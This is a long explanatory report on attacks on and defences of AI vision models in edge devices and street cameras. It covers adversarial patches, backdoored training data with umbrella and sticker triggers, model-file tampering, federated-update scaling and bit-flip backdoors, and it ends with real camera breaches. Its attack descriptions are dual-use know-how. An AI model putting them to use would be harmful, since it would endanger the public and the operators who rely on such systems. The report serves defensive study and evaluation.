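Masking gives a guarantee that does cover patches. The defence covers parts of the picture with blank squares, called masks, placed so that at least one hides any patch up to a chosen size. Suppose a clean picture gets the answer "bus" under every pair of masks, and an attacker then adds a patch. The mask that hides the patch still gives "bus", whichever second mask the defence adds. A mask that misses the patch may give a wrong answer, but that answer changes to "bus" when the second mask hides the patch. The defence can therefore recover the right answer by looking for a mask whose answer stays the same under every second mask.

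Engineers can use this argument before deployment to calculate how many clean test pictures would withstand any patch. The problem is harder for a camera in the street, because its picture may already contain a patch. PatchCURE, an earlier masking defence, often recovers the right answer from such a picture but cannot certify it. Its certificate requires every pair of masks to give the same answer as the unmasked picture, and masking a successful patch changes the answer.

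*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) solved this by using up to four masks. If the model's answer under every pair of masks matches its answer for the uncovered picture, MRCert treats the picture as clean and tests combinations of three masks before issuing a certificate. Otherwise, it looks for one mask under which the answer stays the same when any three others are added. The researchers tested it on ImageNet photographs, including 500 they had attacked with patches.

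| | MRCert | PatchCURE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on clean pictures | 81.3% | 81.6% |
| Correct on attacked pictures, 16-pixel patch | 62.4% | 67.6% |
| Correct on attacked pictures, 32-pixel patch | 49.0% | 62.2% |
| Correct and certified when the patch fools the unprotected model, 16 pixels | 35.1% | 0% |
| Correct and certified when the patch fools the unprotected model, 32 pixels | 24.8% | 0% |

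PatchCURE gives more correct answers, but unlike PatchCURE, MRCert can indicate which answers on attacked pictures are safe to act on. A barrier or a car could act on a certified answer and treat the others with caution. Another defence, based on smoothing, can also certify answers on attacked pictures, but its accuracy on clean ones was only 71.4 percent.

The guarantee assumes that the picture contains at most one square patch of the chosen size. A 32-pixel patch covers only 2 percent of each picture, while a printed garment on a nearby person can cover much more. MRCert may also certify the wrong answer if the model misreads the clean picture.

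With nine masks, there are 256 combinations of up to four, including the uncovered picture, and testing them all at 10 milliseconds each would take 2.6 seconds. Zhou and colleagues needed 34 hours on a desktop graphics card to certify the 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set, or about 2.4 seconds per picture. They did not test MRCert on an edge device, where it would probably take longer.

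MRCert classifies whole pictures, whereas a street camera has to find people and vehicles within them. DetectorGuard is closer to this task. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes it as the first provable defence against patches that hide objects. It uses a robust classifier to check whether the detector has missed something that looks like an object, and raises an alarm if so. It reduced performance on clean pictures by under 1 percent. Its guarantee covers only some objects and only patches within a set limit, and an operator still has to decide how to respond to an alarm.

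### Switching between models

A defender can also make it harder for the attacker to know which model will answer. Qian and colleagues' EI-MTD was an early design of this kind for edge devices. They trained six small networks together, using a measure of error that penalised similarity:

total error = average distance from the teacher's scores + λ × similarity of the gradients

The similarity term measures the angle between the gradients of the two networks whose gradients are most alike. If the gradients point the same way, an alteration that fools one network will probably fool the other. A larger λ pushes the networks' gradients further apart.

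Qian and colleagues put the networks on six Raspberry Pis. A device that receives a picture sends it to an edge server, which chooses one of the six at random, with unequal probabilities, to classify it. The researchers calculated these probabilities assuming that the attacker knows them and picks the best response. When every picture was an attack, one network received 31 percent of the pictures and another 9 percent.

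When an attack was designed to transfer well, 59 percent of the altered pictures still fooled the system, compared with 71 percent for one of the networks by itself. The attackers had no access to the networks, but a thief who captured all six devices could look for one alteration that works on most of them, much as the makers of printed patterns average over angles and lighting.

The device runs only one small network, so the extra computation is modest. But every picture travels to the server and on to another device, which loses much of the speed and privacy of local processing. The system also fails if the server does. A battery-powered sensor or a moving car could hardly work this way.

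Switching at random also gives an attacker repeated chances. If an altered picture succeeds 20 percent of the time, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed 89 percent of the time. This matters if a single wrong answer opens a gate. A person hiding from a camera, however, has to fool the system in almost every frame.

### A different model on each device

Giving every device its own permanent model avoids the network traffic and is meant to stop a thief from using one stolen model to attack the whole fleet. Engineers can make the models differ by varying the random starting weights, the training data or the architecture.

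Networks with different weights can still share the same weaknesses, however. Reordering and scaling neurons, described earlier as a protection against side channels, can change every weight in a layer, but the network still gives the same answers and the same altered pictures still fool it. Separately trained networks do not match so exactly, but they learn similar features from similar data, so attacks often transfer between them. As Oesch and colleagues point out, researchers have trained groups of networks to have different gradients or features, but they designed these groups to vote together. A fleet in which each device runs only one member of the group loses the benefit of the vote.

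Oesch and colleagues propose a test in which testers steal one model, prepare attacks on it, and measure how well the attacks work on the other devices. The testers should then repeat this with two stolen models, then three, because the protection probably shrinks with each capture. The fleet's owner also has to train, check and update many models instead of one. Using a different model on each device doesn't help if the devices all share a password or a software flaw.

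In *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) limit the damage from a stolen model by giving each device a different copy. Their method, VeilNN, makes these copies without retraining each model, by inserting extra neurons, slightly changing the weights, and splitting or merging layers. They report an average defence success of 49 percent against attacks prepared on another device's copy, and 81 percent at best, so on average about half of these attacks still work.

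### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A thief who takes a camera usually gets its input filter along with the model. The thief can then search for a pattern that both fools the model and passes through the filter, which researchers call an adaptive attack. A test without adaptive attacks may show only that the defence stops attackers who don't know about it. Quantization, for example, hid the gradient from some attacks but did not remove the weakness.

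*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) ran such tests on several defences. SAC, which uses a neural network to find and remove patches, was easy to bypass because an attacker can use that network's gradients to search for a patch it fails to detect. PAD, which also locates patches, remained largely effective. Jedi held up fairly well because patches without the unusual detail it detects tend to be weaker attacks.

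PatchBlock might benefit in the same way, since it also looks for statistical oddities. But Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested it only against existing types of patch, none designed to evade it. They concede that an adaptive attacker might do better, so their recovery figures are best read as an upper estimate.

An attacker who knows the model on one device can use it to defeat defences on others. Zhang and colleagues compared existing defences on a simple network and found that they gave some protection when the attacker had no access to the model. Once the attacker had a copy from another device, only retraining with different settings still worked. Adding randomness did not help, because the attacker could run the copy many times and prepare an attack for its average behaviour.

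### Why a review found no such defences

The May 2026 review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues lacks defences against adversarial attacks, which is surprising because PatchBlock and EI-MTD are clearly meant for edge devices. Of the 61 experimental papers they selected, 17 described attacks, six of them adversarial, and 44 described defences. Of those 44, 27 (61 percent) covered defences against theft, more than the half stated in the abstract.

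The search terms may explain part of this imbalance. Every paper had to contain "on-device inference", "edge inference", "on-device model", "mobile AI" or "TinyML" in its title, abstract or keywords. EI-MTD uses "edge intelligence" instead. PatchBlock uses "EdgeAI" and appeared after the review's cut-off date of December 2025. The search for defences included "trusted execution", "obfuscation" and "privacy-preserving", which favour work on secrecy, but left out "robustness", "certified" and "adversarial training". The separate search for attacks included "adversarial", so it could have found some of the missing defences, but only those that also used one of the five required phrases.

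The selection rules narrowed the field further. The review covered only work on the inference phase, which could exclude adversarial training, and left out general defences that nobody had tried on a small device. It also sorted the papers by their main technique, and its summary of what each defence protects against is not always complete. For example, the text describes FakeNN, a selected defence, as protecting against both theft and adversarial attacks, but the summary table lists only theft. The review is good evidence that researchers who write about on-device models have concentrated on theft, but not that there are no defences against altered inputs.

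## Can a model be corrupted before or after it is installed?

An attacker can corrupt a model at any stage, from the pictures it learns from to the memory it runs in. The access required varies widely. A contractor who labels training pictures never has to go near the camera, while someone who wants to flip bits in the camera's memory must first get a program running on the camera. Signatures and startup checks catch many changes made after the model's release, but not flaws it already had when its maker approved it.

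### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning is tampering with training examples so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Crude poisoning makes the model worse at everything, which ordinary tests reveal, but a model with a backdoor can pass those tests.

In an early experiment, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (*BadNets*, 2017) added pictures of stop signs to a detector's training data, with a yellow square pasted on each sign and the label changed to "speed limit". The detector then misclassified 90.3 percent of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered signs was 89.3 percent, compared with 90.0 percent for a detector trained on clean data. When the researchers stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

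An attacker can poison training data by changing only the labels and leaving the pictures alone. In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) did this using a person holding an umbrella overhead as the trigger. They searched 118,287 training pictures for those where the box marking a person had its top edge level with the box marking an umbrella and its sides within the umbrella box's width, and found 1,779 (1.5 percent). In one version they relabelled the person as a stop sign, and in another they deleted the person's label. They then trained two common detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv8, on the altered data.

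The researchers filmed people with umbrellas at distances of 1 to 17 metres, in light ranging from a dim corridor to strong sun. The attack succeeded in about 99 percent of frames. The detection score on ordinary test pictures fell by less than one point. A defence designed to detect suspicious inputs flagged only 5 of 30 triggered pictures in the stop-sign version and 1 of 30 in the other version.

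This backdoor would also hide every innocent person with an umbrella, so a city might notice it on the first rainy day. The usual tests miss it because they average the results over all the test pictures. If umbrellas are as common there as in the training pictures, the trigger appears in only about 75 of the 5,000 test pictures. A tester who scored people with umbrellas separately would see the problem, but would need a reason to run that check.

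Other results are less favourable to the attacker. *BadDet+* (2026) tested several existing attacks on traffic-sign detectors and concluded that to make objects disappear, the attacker must interfere with the training as well as poison the data. The two studies used different triggers and pictures, which may explain the conflict. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), traffic cones on closed roads triggered a backdoor in 57 of 100 pictures.

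A developer can check for poisoning by having a second contractor relabel a random sample of the training data. If 1.5 percent of the pictures are poisoned, a sample of 300 has a 99 percent chance of containing at least one. But honest labelling mistakes are also common, so someone has to notice that the wrong labels all involve umbrellas.

### A downloaded base model

Many developers start from a public model, and its supplier has far more freedom to corrupt it than a labelling contractor does. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) consider a supplier who publishes a detector with a backdoor triggered by an ordinary mug. They inserted photographs of the mug, taken from many angles, into the training pictures at different sizes and positions so that the mug would trigger the backdoor almost anywhere in the picture. They poisoned 30 percent of the training pictures to make the detector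 mislabel objects and 70 percent to make it miss them. A customer who checked the data would notice this much poisoning, but customers receive only the finished model. A supplier can also hide behaviour that appears only after the model is compressed, as described earlier.

Adapting the model to a new task may leave the backdoor in place. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored detector of American signs and retrained its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish ones. The new detector was 74.9 percent accurate on ordinary signs and 61.6 percent on signs with the trigger. The neurons that responded to the trigger were in the earlier layers, which the retraining had not changed. When the researchers amplified these neurons' signals 20-fold before publishing the model, accuracy fell to 45.1 percent on signs with the trigger and 68.3 percent on ordinary signs.

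*DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) describes several ways to detect or remove a backdoor. For each possible answer, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest alteration that makes the model give that answer for any picture. An unusually small alteration suggests a trigger. This search is better suited to a trigger like a yellow square than to one like an umbrella, which depends on a relation between two objects. Fine-pruning deletes neurons that contribute little on normal pictures, and can reduce accuracy. These methods need retraining or a large set of test pictures, so developers have to apply them before installing the model on a device.

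An attacker might also replace an honest supplier's model on its way to the customer. The customer can detect this by comparing the file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, with the published hash. In 2017, Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular public collection of models. They found 22 entries with no hash and one popular model whose hash did not match its file. None of the 24 comments on that model mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues recommended that model collections require digital signatures.

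### Training across many devices

Federated learning gives every participating device some influence over the shared model. Each device trains the current model on its own data and sends back an update, the change it proposes to every weight. Al-Masri (2026), in *FedTether*, describes the standard method, federated averaging, in which devices with more examples count for more:

new weights = old weights + (n₁u₁ + … + n_Ku_K) / (n₁ + … + n_K)

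Here uᵢ is the update from device i, nᵢ is the number of examples it trained on, and K is the number of devices. With 100 devices and equal amounts of data, the server simply adds the updates and divides by 100. Suppose one attacker wants to move the model by d and sends 100d:

(100d + u₂ + … + u₁₀₀) / 100 = d + (u₂ + … + u₁₀₀) / 100 ≈ d

An attacker who controls one of 100 devices can replace the shared model with a backdoored copy in a single round if the other 99 updates nearly cancel out. This may happen when training is almost finished and honest devices send only small changes in different directions. *Towards Security and Safety of Edge AI*, a survey by Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues, cites experiments in which one participant poisoned a model in one round. The model slowly recovers once the attack stops, and some attack goals take many rounds or many compromised devices.

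An update 100 times the normal size is easy to spot. With clipping, the server shortens any update longer than a limit C to length C, so one attacker among 100 devices can move the model by at most C/100 per round. Moving it by a distance C takes one attacker at least 100 rounds, or ten attackers working together at least ten, and updates from the honest devices may move it back in the meantime.

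The server can also replace the average with a method less sensitive to extreme values. If five devices send changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 100 for one weight, the average is 20.16 but the median is 0.2. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives 0.23. Multi-Krum compares whole updates and keeps those closest to their neighbours.

All these methods assume that honest devices send similar updates. But if only 10 of 100 street cameras ever see a tram, the weights that help recognise trams may change noticeably in only those 10 updates. The median change across the 100 updates is then close to zero, and the shared model learns nothing about trams. Multi-Krum may reject the 10 updates. As *ProDiGy* (2025) explains, differences between honest devices also make malicious updates harder to detect, especially if several attackers coordinate.

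Al-Masri measured these effects with ten simulated devices, three of them malicious. The pictures differed strongly from one device to another. The table shows the final accuracy on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10 percent.

| Method | Small, stealthy changes | Reversed updates | Large random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 68.1% | 55.1% | 9.4% |
| Median | 49.2% | 46.9% | 71.3% |
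| Trimmed mean | 59.0% | 47.2% | 9.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 38.7% | 55.2% | 72.6% |
| FedTether | 68.5% | 60.0% | 72.4% |

Large random noise, which could come from a broken sensor as easily as from an attacker, ruined the ordinary average. Against small changes, the ordinary average did better than the three older defences, probably because those defences discarded useful updates from honest devices. Multi-Krum did worst even though Al-Masri gave it the number of attackers. His own method, FedTether, measures how far each update is from the median and reduces the influence of only the clear outliers. When there are no clear outliers, it is identical to the ordinary average.

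The attackers in FedTether's experiment did not coordinate or adapt to the defence. An attacker who knew the method could keep its updates just below the threshold for an outlier. The experiment also measured only overall accuracy, which a well-made backdoor hardly changes, so it does not show that FedTether would block a backdoor. Clipping also works less well with unusual devices. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) reports that one version of clipping can lose much of its accuracy under attack when devices' data differ.

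### What the updates reveal

Federated learning keeps the raw pictures on the device, but an update can contain enough information to reconstruct them. Suppose a device trains on a single picture x, and a layer computes z = Wx + b. If gᵢ is the gradient for the bias bᵢ, the gradient for the weight Wᵢⱼ is gᵢxⱼ. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives xⱼ, the brightness of pixel j, and repeating this for every j gives the whole picture.

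Real updates usually combine many pictures and several training steps, so simple division no longer works. An attacker can instead adjust an arbitrary picture, as in model inversion, until its gradient matches the observed one. Wingarz and colleagues report that such attacks sometimes recover a picture pixel by pixel. A curious server operator can also work out which device a known record came from, because that device's model tends to have the smallest error on that record.

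Secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing individual updates. In a simple version, two devices agree on a random number, say 5.0. The first adds it to its update of 0.3 and sends 5.3, and the second subtracts it from its update of 0.1 and sends -4.9. The server adds these and gets 0.4, the correct total, without learning either update. Larger groups use a different random number for each pair of devices.

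The same masking also hides malicious updates. The server can no longer calculate a median, compare neighbouring updates or shorten an overlong one, because it has only the masked values and their total. Honest devices can clip their own updates before masking them, but a malicious device won't. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026) describes this as a general trade-off between privacy and the ability to detect manipulation.

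Devices can instead add random noise to their updates, which can still be inspected but become less precise. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) found in experiments with such noise that as few as two compromised devices could stop a model protected by Multi-Krum from settling on a solution when the devices' data were very uneven.

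A city has to choose which risk matters more. It might let the server see updates from cameras that the city owns and can inspect. Updates from patients' medical wearables are more sensitive, so the case for hiding them is stronger.

### Tampering with an installed model

A finished model is a file that someone with access to the device or its software can replace. Li, Hua and colleagues showed that an attacker can add a backdoor to such a file without retraining it. Their DeepPayload attack attaches a second, very small network that looks for the trigger and controls a switch:

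answer = m × attacker's answer + (1 - m) × normal answer

The value m is 1 if the small network detects the trigger and 0 otherwise. On five well-known image classifiers, the addition took less than 2 milliseconds per picture and reduced accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points.

The researchers tested the trigger detector on photographs taken by 30 volunteers. When the trigger was a red alert icon on a phone screen, the detector found it in 89.3 percent of the pictures that contained it. The paper's summary instead presents 93.5 percent as the attack's success rate, but that is the share of all pictures, with or without the icon, that the detector classified correctly. When the trigger was a handwritten sign, the detector found it in 58.1 percent of the pictures that contained it.

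The researchers then tried to replace the models in 116 Android apps. They succeeded with 54, or 47 percent, meaning that the app still ran normally with the altered model. These included a payment app with over 100 million downloads. Of the 62 failures, 34 were apps protected against repackaging, for example by checking their own signature and refusing to run if someone had changed them. Most of the others failed because the attack software did not support their file formats or inputs.

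The paper shows the resulting misbehaviour in three apps. A traffic-sign app mistook a stop sign with a sticker on it for a no-stopping sign, and a face authentication app identified a person holding the trigger as somebody else. The antivirus service VirusTotal flagged none of the 54 altered apps. A follow-up, *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025), extracted 89 models from 38,387 apps. It uses triggers that people cannot see and reports an attack success rate 12.5 percent higher on average than DeepPayload's.

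An attacker can also alter the code that prepares a model's input, which a check of the model file alone would not detect. Sang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the Model*, collected 517 apps with models, of which 320 used Google's ML Kit software. In 261 of the 320, they inserted code that changes a picture's size or rotation. The paper gives this as an 82 percent success rate among the ML Kit apps, which is about half of all the apps collected. The researchers showed the effect on only two apps, where face detection and the separation of a person from the background stopped working once the pictures were rotated.

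In both studies, the victim has to install the altered app, perhaps from an unofficial store. Li, Hua and colleagues add that an attacker could replace a model while an app downloads it, or while it is in storage that other apps can write to. On a street camera, the attacker would need control of the software (A2) or the device itself (A3).

### Flipping bits in memory

A model can be corrupted after the device loads it into memory, even if the stored file is untouched. In the quantization example, the weight 0.34 is stored as 134, or 10000110 in binary. Flipping the first bit gives 6, which stands for -0.94. If 0.34 is stored as a 32-bit floating-point number instead, flipping the most significant exponent bit does far more damage, changing the weight to about 10³⁸.

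Memory chips store bits as electric charges arranged in rows. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses certain rows so often that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. The program needs no special privileges, but it must run on the same machine as the model.

Changing one 8-bit weight in a quantized network can do only limited damage, but these networks usually keep a few numbers, such as biases, at higher precision. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) targeted those numbers in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*. One random flip among them typically lowered a ResNet-18 classifier's accuracy by 75 percentage points, while a flip in its 8-bit weights typically did not change accuracy.

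The tests covered six image and speech networks and four language models. Assuming the attacker could place bit flips freely among the sensitive numbers, the attack reduced each model to guessing in 81.5 to 100 percent of runs. No model needed more than 24 flips in a typical successful run, and ResNet-18 needed four. The attacker had to know the network's architecture but not its weights. On a real server with standard protection against Rowhammer, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 96.1 to 13.4 percent, close to the 11.2 percent expected from guessing.

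Planting a backdoor this way requires more precision but can take even fewer bit flips. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes inserting one into full-precision models by flipping a single bit. The trigger worked 99.6 percent of the time on average, and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by only 0.06 percent. *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) reports attacks on models running on a graphics processor that shares memory with the main processor, an arrangement also common on edge boards. The backdoors succeeded 88.9 percent of the time on an Intel desktop chip.

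The attack is difficult even when it needs only a few bit flips. According to *ROBBIN* (2026), only about 0.05 percent of memory cells are vulnerable, and their positions differ from chip to chip. An attacker therefore has to study each device separately, which makes the method poorly suited to attacking a whole fleet. On a camera that runs only its maker's software, an attacker would also have to break in before running any other program, and an intruder with full control could simply replace the model.

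Error-correcting memory can repair isolated bit flips, though ID Tech Wire's *OneFlip Attack Shows How a Single Bit Flip Can Backdoor AI* notes that not all devices have it. Software can also periodically recalculate the hash of the weights in memory to detect changes. Restarting the device reloads the weights from storage, which removes the damage if the stored file is intact.

### Checking what a device runs

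Device makers use cryptographic signatures to protect the software and the model after release. The maker signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A signed update works as follows:

1. The maker calculates a hash of the complete package, including the software, the model and its settings, and signs it together with a version number.
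2. The device recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the maker's public key. If even one bit has changed, the check fails.
3. The device compares the version number with a protected counter that can only go up, and rejects anything older.
4. It installs the update next to the working version and restarts. Once the new version runs properly, it raises the counter.

The third step prevents rollback. Without it, an attacker could install an old version that has a known flaw but still carries a valid signature.

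Secure boot repeats the check whenever the device starts:

1. The chip first runs a small program in permanent memory that nobody can rewrite. It holds the public key, or a hash of it.
2. This program checks the signature of the bootloader, which loads the operating system, and runs it only if the signature is valid.
3. The bootloader checks the operating system in the same way.
4. The operating system checks the application, the preprocessing code and the model before it starts them.

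Some products may stop after the third step, which lets an attacker replace the model without breaking secure boot. Secure boot also can't detect bits that flip after startup. However, it doesn't need many resources, and Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a survey of TinyML that counts it among the few protections a microcontroller can run.

Attestation lets a server check a device from a distance:

1. The server sends the device a new random number.
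2. While starting, the device has recorded hashes of everything it loaded. Its protected hardware signs these together with the random number.
3. The server checks the signature, the random number and the hashes against its list of approved versions.
4. If everything matches, it lets the device join the network, receive a model key or take part in training.

The random number stops a compromised device from replaying an answer it gave before it was compromised. Sen and Dasgupta point out that attestation adds network traffic and requires careful key management, which is hard when there are many types of device. They also warn that a compromised update server can spread malicious code widely. If the attacker can also use the signing key, every device will accept that code as genuine.

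These checks confirm that a model is approved but cannot show that it is sound. If a labelling contractor had planted the umbrella backdoor, the maker would have signed the model in good faith, and every camera would have passed attestation while running it. The checks would also miss remote access that a supplier had built into the approved software, as in the Slovak traffic cameras described in the next section.

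Federated learning makes this worse because the approved model keeps changing. If a server like Bengaluru's signs each merged model automatically, a poisoned update can reach the whole fleet with a valid signature within one round. The city would have to test every merged model on pictures of both typical and unusual scenes before signing it, and keep the previous model ready to reissue under a new version number.

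## What have break-ins to city cameras shown?

Intruders have broken into city cameras mostly through exposed keys, missing passwords and hidden access routes. They have taken footage, login details and lists of locations, but nobody is known to have fooled or altered an AI model in the cases that follow.

### A licence-plate camera taken from its pole

Flock Safety is an American company whose cameras photograph passing vehicles for police forces, towns and businesses. In September 2026 a group calling itself stegan0gram took down one of these cameras from above a road and copied nearly all of its storage. The news sites 404 Media and WIRED analysed the files together, and Cox (2026) describes their findings in *Hackers Stole Flock’s Camera Software*. Lee (2026) examined the published copy and reports in *Flock cameras are riddled with security vulnerabilities and hard-coded credentials*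 that the camera had probably hung in Wauwatosa, a suburb of Milwaukee.

Image processing was split between the camera and Flock's servers. The camera's software detected people, vehicles, licence plates and bicycles, cropped the useful frames and uploaded them over the mobile network. The servers then apparently read the plates and identified each vehicle's colour, make and model. The analysts found no sign of active face recognition. The plate detector sometimes misidentified bumper stickers as plates, and once did the same with an American flag patch on a motorcyclist's saddlebag.

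Logs covering about 21 days show that the camera produced roughly 1.6 million images of 50,200 vehicles, or about 76,000 images a day. A typical vehicle triggered 28 images, and some triggered more than 100. News reports have confused this logged total with the number of images the hackers obtained. For example, the summary of Sinkewicz's *Former Secret Service cybercrime expert weighs in on privacy* (2026) states that the camera yielded 1.6 million images. According to TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026), the readable footage included 27,321 silent clips of one to two seconds each, or 8 to 15 hours in total. Tests found people in only 11 clips, all on motorcycles.

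Flock had said its cameras were protected by on-device encryption, and the camera did encrypt this footage. But it kept the key in an unencrypted part of its storage (Constantin, 2026, *Why just destroy them*). Some phone apps make the same mistake when they ship an encrypted model together with its key. Much of the camera's most sensitive storage stayed encrypted, and the hackers could not read it.

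The camera's operating system was badly out of date. Flock built the software in June 2025 on Android 8.1, which Google released in 2017 and stopped supporting in 2021. The software's latest security fixes dated from June 2018. Lee names two publicly known flaws, either of which would probably let any program on the camera take full control of it, though he had no camera to test them on.

Lee also found an access key written into a software library that 19 of the camera's 20 Flock apps share. The camera uses this key to get its own login details from Flock's servers. Lee presumes that the same key would work for getting any other Flock camera's login details, but he did not test this because connecting to the servers without permission is illegal. Sinkewicz's expert is right that the hackers did not breach Flock's cloud network, but if Lee is right, a thief could use one stolen camera to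 get the login details of others.

Flock replied that removing or tampering with its cameras is illegal. It added that it had received no report through its procedure for disclosing flaws and lacked the detail to assess the claims.

Flock Safety had received similar warnings in 2025, when the security researcher Jon Gaines documented ways to take full control of several of its devices. In its *Gunshot Detection and License Plate Reader Security Alert*, the company acknowledged credentials written into the software and an open debugging connection. In a later response, Flock Safety (2025) argued that an attacker would need physical access to a device and "intimate knowledge" of its hardware. That is limited reassurance for a camera on a roadside pole, especially since anyone has been able to download and study a copy of the software since September 2026.

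Flock had also said that images stay on a camera only briefly after upload, but the recovered clips seem to contradict this. The logs may help to explain why. They contain more than 27,000 errors from attempts to save pictures when the storage was full, which would be less likely to happen if the camera deleted uploaded images promptly.

Gaines also found flaws in a separate roadside computer that Flock sells. NIST's *CVE-2025-59404 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's list of known flaws, calls it an "Edge AI Compute Device" and says that one version shipped with its bootloader unlocked, which let an attacker change the stored software directly. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59408* (2025) adds that the same version shipped with secure boot disabled. Anyone with physical access to such a computer could have replaced its AI model with a backdoored one, and the computer would have started it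 without a warning.

### Open video feeds and a map of the fleet

Flock also makes the Condor, a camera that turns and zooms to follow people. In December 2025 at least 60 Condors were streaming to the open internet without a password. For *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves*, a 404 Media reporter stood at a junction in Bakersfield, California, and watched himself live on his phone. Visitors to the exposed pages could also download 30 days of recordings, read log files and change settings. Gaines and another researcher, Benn Jordan, had found many of the cameras with a public search engine for connected devices.

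Flock Safety's *Update on Limited Condor Device Configuration Issue* (2025) gives a milder account. It says a debugging page was temporarily accessible on a very small number of devices and did not allow anyone to control a camera. In the company's view, outsiders could see only what they might have seen from a public road. However, both 404 Media and WPTV's *Flock Safety exposed live police camera feeds in internet data breach* report that outsiders could manipulate the feeds.

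The exposed feeds also showed more than a passer-by could see from a public road, because viewers could go back through the past 30 days of footage and look through cameras in several states at once. In Brookhaven, Georgia, a Condor camera zoomed in on a man on rollerblades and tracked him, and minutes later he appeared on another exposed feed farther along the path. Jordan used footage from the feeds to identify particular people.

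A third Flock case involved an exposed access key for an online map service rather than a camera. The researcher Joshua Michael reported the key to Flock in November 2025, and Flock closed the gap in December. Flock learned that Michael had kept the data when he published a map of its devices in September 2026. Mazurov (2026), in *Flock Wants The Most Detailed Map of Its Surveillance Cameras Taken Offline*, counts more than 170,000 cameras on the map and over 130,000 other devices, including 27,000 acoustic sensors. Flock had told the press that it operated more than 120,000 cameras. The Intercept visited six of the mapped locations in Arizona and found a camera at each.

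Flock told customers in a notice that the data contained only names, locations and device types, and its lawyers accuse Michael of unlawful access. The notice appears in *Flock now says it got hacked mere weeks before Bishop Fox arrived* (van Pelt, 2026), a critical account on a site that campaigns against such surveillance. Even without video, a thief could use the list of locations to find a camera of a given type, and somebody who wants to avoid the cameras could use it to plan a route.

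### Hidden access in Slovak speed cameras

In August 2026 Slovakia's National Security Authority, the NBÚ, warned of remote access built into the NERO R-ONE speed camera. The cameras contained 12 preset phone numbers with the Russian country code, according to PCWPlus.hu's *Orosz telefonszámokról vezérelhető hátsó kaput találtak szlovák traffipaxokban*. Tom's Hardware's *Slovakia discovers Russian backdoors in 279 new traffic cameras* reports that a text message from one of these numbers could enable remote control of the camera and access to its network. Anyone who knew a camera's network address could also watch its live video without a password.

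A company in Cyprus had sold the cameras, but they appear to be a renamed Russian model from St Petersburg. The opposition party Progressive Slovakia raised this suspicion in early August, and the Interior Ministry at first dismissed it, according to The Insider's *Cyprus-sourced road cameras for Slovakia were manufactured in Russia* (2026). The cameras were part of a €30 million modernisation project with European Union funding.

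Reports differ on how far the project had got. Tom's Hardware describes the 279 cameras as newly installed, while The Insider writes that the ministry had planned to buy them. Teraz.sk's *NBÚ* (2026), published on the day of the warning, reports that one type of camera was due to enter test operation. According to Monitor's *Slovaki odkrili, da Rusi vohunijo za njimi prek prometnih kamer* (2026), the ministry then switched off the cameras already installed, and an independent auditor is to review the system.

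The findings show that a means of access existed, but they do not prove that somebody in Russia used it. The case is still more serious than a forgotten password, because the hidden numbers came with the product. A city that followed every instruction in the manual would still have installed them.

### One administrator account at Verkada

In March 2021, hackers obtained administrator access to the online platform of Verkada, another American camera company. They could watch live video from about 150,000 of its customers' cameras, in places such as hospitals, schools, prisons and factories. They told the press they could also run their own commands on the cameras. The platform let customers search recordings by a person's clothing or face, so an intruder could use it to find people as well as watch them.

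In August 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, took action against Verkada. It alleged that the hackers had come in through a flaw in a customer support server, and that Verkada had failed to take basic precautions such as requiring strong passwords and encrypting customer data. The settlement required Verkada to set up a full security programme. The company also paid a $2.95 million penalty, but this was for marketing emails that broke the law on spam, not for the breach.

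### Hacked cameras in war, and talking crossings

States have used other people's cameras to follow troops and leaders. In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Britain and other countries described a campaign by Russian military intelligence that targeted more than 10,000 internet-connected cameras. About 80 percent were in Ukraine, and others were in neighbouring countries. The agencies concluded that Russia wanted to track aid shipments near borders, railway stations and military sites. The attackers tried default and guessed passwords. The number of cameras they got into is smaller or unknown.

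The *Financial Times* reported in March 2026 that Israel had been able to access nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras for years. Israeli intelligence reportedly used them to learn the routines of the guards around Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, before the air strike that killed him. The report relies on unnamed sources, and the technical flaw is not public. If the report is accurate, the cameras didn't need built-in AI to be useful to the intruders, who could analyse the video on their own computers.

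Tampering with street equipment has been less serious so far. In April 2025, pedestrians in Palo Alto and nearby Californian cities pressed crossing buttons and heard imitations of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Someone had replaced the recorded messages, probably by connecting to the buttons from a nearby phone with an unchanged default password. The traffic lights kept working, but blind pedestrians rely on the messages, so a false "safe to cross" could do far more harm.

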